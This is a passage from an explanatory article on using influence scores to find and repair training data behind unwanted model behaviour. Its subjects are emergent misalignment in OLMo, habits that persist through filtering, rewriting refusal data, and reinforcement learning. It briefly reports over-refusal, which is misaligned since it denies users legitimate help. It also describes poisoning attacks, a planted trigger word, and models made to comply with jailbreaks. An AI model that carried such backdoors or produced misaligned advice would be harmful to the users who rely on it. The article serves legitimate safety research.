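For the influence target, the researchers weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question. Good and bad answers therefore count in opposite directions, which helps cancel what they have in common, such as being in English. They removed 20% of the training data in several ways and retrained the model, repeating each removal with 12 combinations of random seed and data order. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

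| Training examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | 47% |

Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore captured something that the apparent harmfulness of the advice did not, but removing the most influential examples still left most of the misalignment.

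The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only a small part of the data. One selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another gave 20%. They also divided the data into tenths by influence. Compared with training on random examples, training on the top tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher, and training on the bottom tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell with each step from the top tenth to the bottom, so the scores were informative across the whole ranking.

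The researchers could not explain why the top examples mattered. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. Part of the effect may be that some examples teach the narrow task better, since training on the least influential 20% also reduced bad advice on the original subject, from about 95% to just under 80%.

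The rankings were also partly specific to the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores could still work, but less well than filtering by OLMo's own.

### Habits that survive filtering

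Filtering has worked much less well on a chatbot's everyday habits. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an earlier version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and chose seven habits that became more common, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and refusing harmful requests. They scored every document with EK-FAC, a language model judge and methods based on the model's activations. For each habit, they then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of documents and retrained the model.

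Refusal was the only habit that declined clearly more after the top-ranked documents were removed than after random ones were. Removing the top 10% of documents for another habit, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, did not make it less common, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained such wording. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold type.

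Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of these habits in earlier training, as parts of a general assistant persona that fine-tuning only brought out. Fine-tuning on only coding problems also produced most of the habits, which supports their suspicion. If they are right, a list drawn from the fine-tuning data could not include the texts the model learned these habits from.

One experiment checked whether methods for choosing which training examples to remove could work at all. It mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The bad advice caused emergent misalignment, so removing it should fix the problem. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

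| Method | Bad examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Having a language model read the data worked best, and EK-FAC was barely better than chance at reducing misalignment. Paulo and colleagues got a better result with EK-FAC on their own mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly and EK-FAC did so less well, but filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. The two studies used different data and targets, and neither explains the discrepancy.

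It makes sense for developers to try the simpler method first when they can recognise the bad data on sight. Influence is more useful when they can't. For example, Concept Influence was more reliable than a similarity score on mistakes in school mathematics.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deleting an example only removes what the model would have learned from it, while rewriting it can teach the model something else instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two on the same influential examples in four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

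They wanted to change abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used 300 such questions as the target and selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking. One helpful example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. In one harmful example, the question was whether two obscure pieces of music were similar or "not something you know", and the answer was a comparison instead of an abstention.

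Luo and colleagues then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting only their answers, as either abstentions or attempts to answer. Influence scores predict the effects of deletion and extra weight, but both changes had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers reliably moved abstention in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

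They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives safety scores on two benchmarks after they changed either the supposedly helpful examples or random ones. Higher scores are better. The first benchmark uses jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

| Change to the examples | Jailbreaks, influential | Jailbreaks, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
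|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Given double weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Rewriting training examples had a clearly larger effect than deleting them, but it did not always matter whether the rewritten examples were influential. On the jailbreaks, rewriting random examples to teach the model to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting influential ones.

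However, the safer model's score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to refusing too much, but the score may also measure something else, since rewriting the same examples to comply lowered it to 0.252 too.

The influence formula does not predict that rewriting will work, because a new answer gives the example a new gradient. The score seems to find relevant examples to change. Examples from both ends of the ranking were unusually likely to involve unanswerable questions. Koh and Liang's attack on image classifiers also suggests that editing an example can do much more than deleting it. Targeting one test prediction at a time, they could flip 57% of the 591 that had been correct by making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images. By changing ten images, they could flip all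 but one of the predictions. Relabelling the proponents of an error can correct it for a similar reason, even when the original labels were right.

### When the model generates its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives rewards, trains on its attempts, and then makes new ones. Deleting an attempt changes the next version of the model, which generates different attempts, so there is no fixed training set from which to leave one example out.

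Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by analysing one round at a time. The data is fixed within a round, so they can score each recorded action by its effect on expected reward, using a version of TracIn. They studied PPO, a common training algorithm that uses an estimate of each action's "advantage", which is how much better the action was than the model's usual choice.

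In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a simple game on a grid, these records included bad moves that the algorithm had scored as good, and the reverse. The researchers confirmed this by continuing the game many times from the same positions. The list led to a diagnosis because they could check the suspected cause against a better measurement. Removing the most harmful records in every round also made training faster and raised the final rewards.

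An action that looks harmful within one round may still help later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found such cases in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where an action that steadied the craft seemed harmful at first but improved later behaviour. Their method follows the effect of removing a record through all later training steps. Ignoring the change in future attempts, each step multiplies the parameter shift by:

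*I − (η/b) H*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, *b* is the batch size and *H* is the summed curvature of the batch.

Later training can change the sign of a record's effect. Suppose a record shifts two parameters by (−3, 1), and the reward rises with their sum. The immediate effect is −2, so the record looks harmful. If later training halves the first shift twice and leaves the second alone, the remaining shift is (−0.75, 1), and the effect is +0.25.

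The complete method also accounts for the different attempts the changed model would generate, but this made almost no difference in Liu and colleagues' tests. They checked the scores by removing groups of records and retraining over two rounds. On two simulated walking tasks, predicted and real effects correlated at 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

These correlations are low, but they were enough to improve training. Liu and colleagues trained for up to five rounds, removed the records with the most negative scores, then went back and trained on the rest. Over six tasks, their method needed 42.8% fewer attempts on average to match the performance of standard training. Training twice takes time, so the method was slower overall on two of the six tasks. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to be less toxic, their method was more than three times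 as fast as the standard one.

In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) apply the same idea to language models that learn to reason. They compare the gradient of each attempt with the average gradient on a set of human-preferred solutions and discard attempts whose gradients point in the opposite direction. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share of exact answers by about 6 to 13 percentage points over ordinary PPO in five models. The filter uses worked solutions that ordinary PPO does not have during training, so some of the gain may come from this extra guidance rather than from finding bad attempts.

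Better training does not show that the scores identify which attempts taught the model a behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* tests whether they do on a model deliberately taught to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The cause of this behaviour was known from a similar earlier set-up, where removing the attempts that had received a bonus for this answer weakened the behaviour in all three runs, and removing random attempts had no effect.

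Several attribution methods placed the responsible attempts near the top about four to five times as often as chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well and beat the best method in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found the training steps in which the model was learning anything at all, and among those steps they did no better than chance. A developer could use such scores to skip uninformative data, but not to find where "QZXBT" came from.

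### Should the model see its most influential examples again?

Developers also use influence to choose data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the value of new data depends on the model's current state, the rest of the data and how much training remains. More texts like those that helped most in the past may add little once the model has learned what they offer, and a text that was useless early on may help after the model has learned the basics.

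The argument is convincing for scores that add up past contributions, as TracIn's do. It is weaker for scores computed only from the current model, since these estimate the effect of a little more training. But these estimates soon lose accuracy, so they have limited use for planning a long training run.

Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and colleagues (2025) to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Common function words and odd words in harmless text had affected the document scores, as well as toxic passages. When the researchers subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and penalised only small clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell to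 between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The tokens they chose with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for larger models, up to 1 billion parameters.

Matlin and colleagues conclude from cases like this that developers should use influence to find general properties of useful data, then test these on new data. Unlike a ranking, which is tied to the model that produced it, a property could be reused. The difficulty is finding such a property. Paulo and colleagues had a ranking that worked, but none of the five plausible properties they tested worked as well.

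Too much filtering can also make a model worse. Matlin and colleagues cite several studies, including *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), in which unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text once training had repeated the smaller filtered set too often. They accept that their proposal fails if simpler ways of choosing data do as well for the same total computation, including the computation spent on attribution. They report no experiments of their own, so this has yet to be tested.

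### Why a useful repair list can be a poor explanation

A repair can succeed even when the scores are wrong about most individual examples. When a developer removes thousands of examples, errors in individual scores partly cancel out, and the ranking only has to be better than chance. Correlations of about 0.2 were enough to speed up reinforcement learning. But a person who asks why a model gave one answer sees perhaps five examples, and has little reason to trust any particular example when the scores are that weak.

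The target is often different too. Paulo and colleagues combined hundreds of answers to 44 questions into one target, so their ranking concerns a general tendency. An example could contribute strongly to that tendency yet have no effect on the answer to a particular question. Self-influence uses no test prediction at all. The outliers that fill so many explanations are the examples to check when looking for wrong labels. Poisoned data, such as the planted political examples that f-INE found, can also be worth removing whichever prediction first raised suspicion.

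A successful repair also doesn't show what caused the original behaviour. If rewriting 2.5% of the answers makes a model abstain more often, the new answers changed its behaviour, but the old ones may not have caused the original behaviour. A filter may work because it removes noise, or because the remaining data happens to suit the task. Matlin and colleagues point out that data changes in general can help even when the reason for trying them was mistaken.

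The hospital model is the reverse case. Its list explained the errors fairly well, but fixing the model required records that were not on the list.
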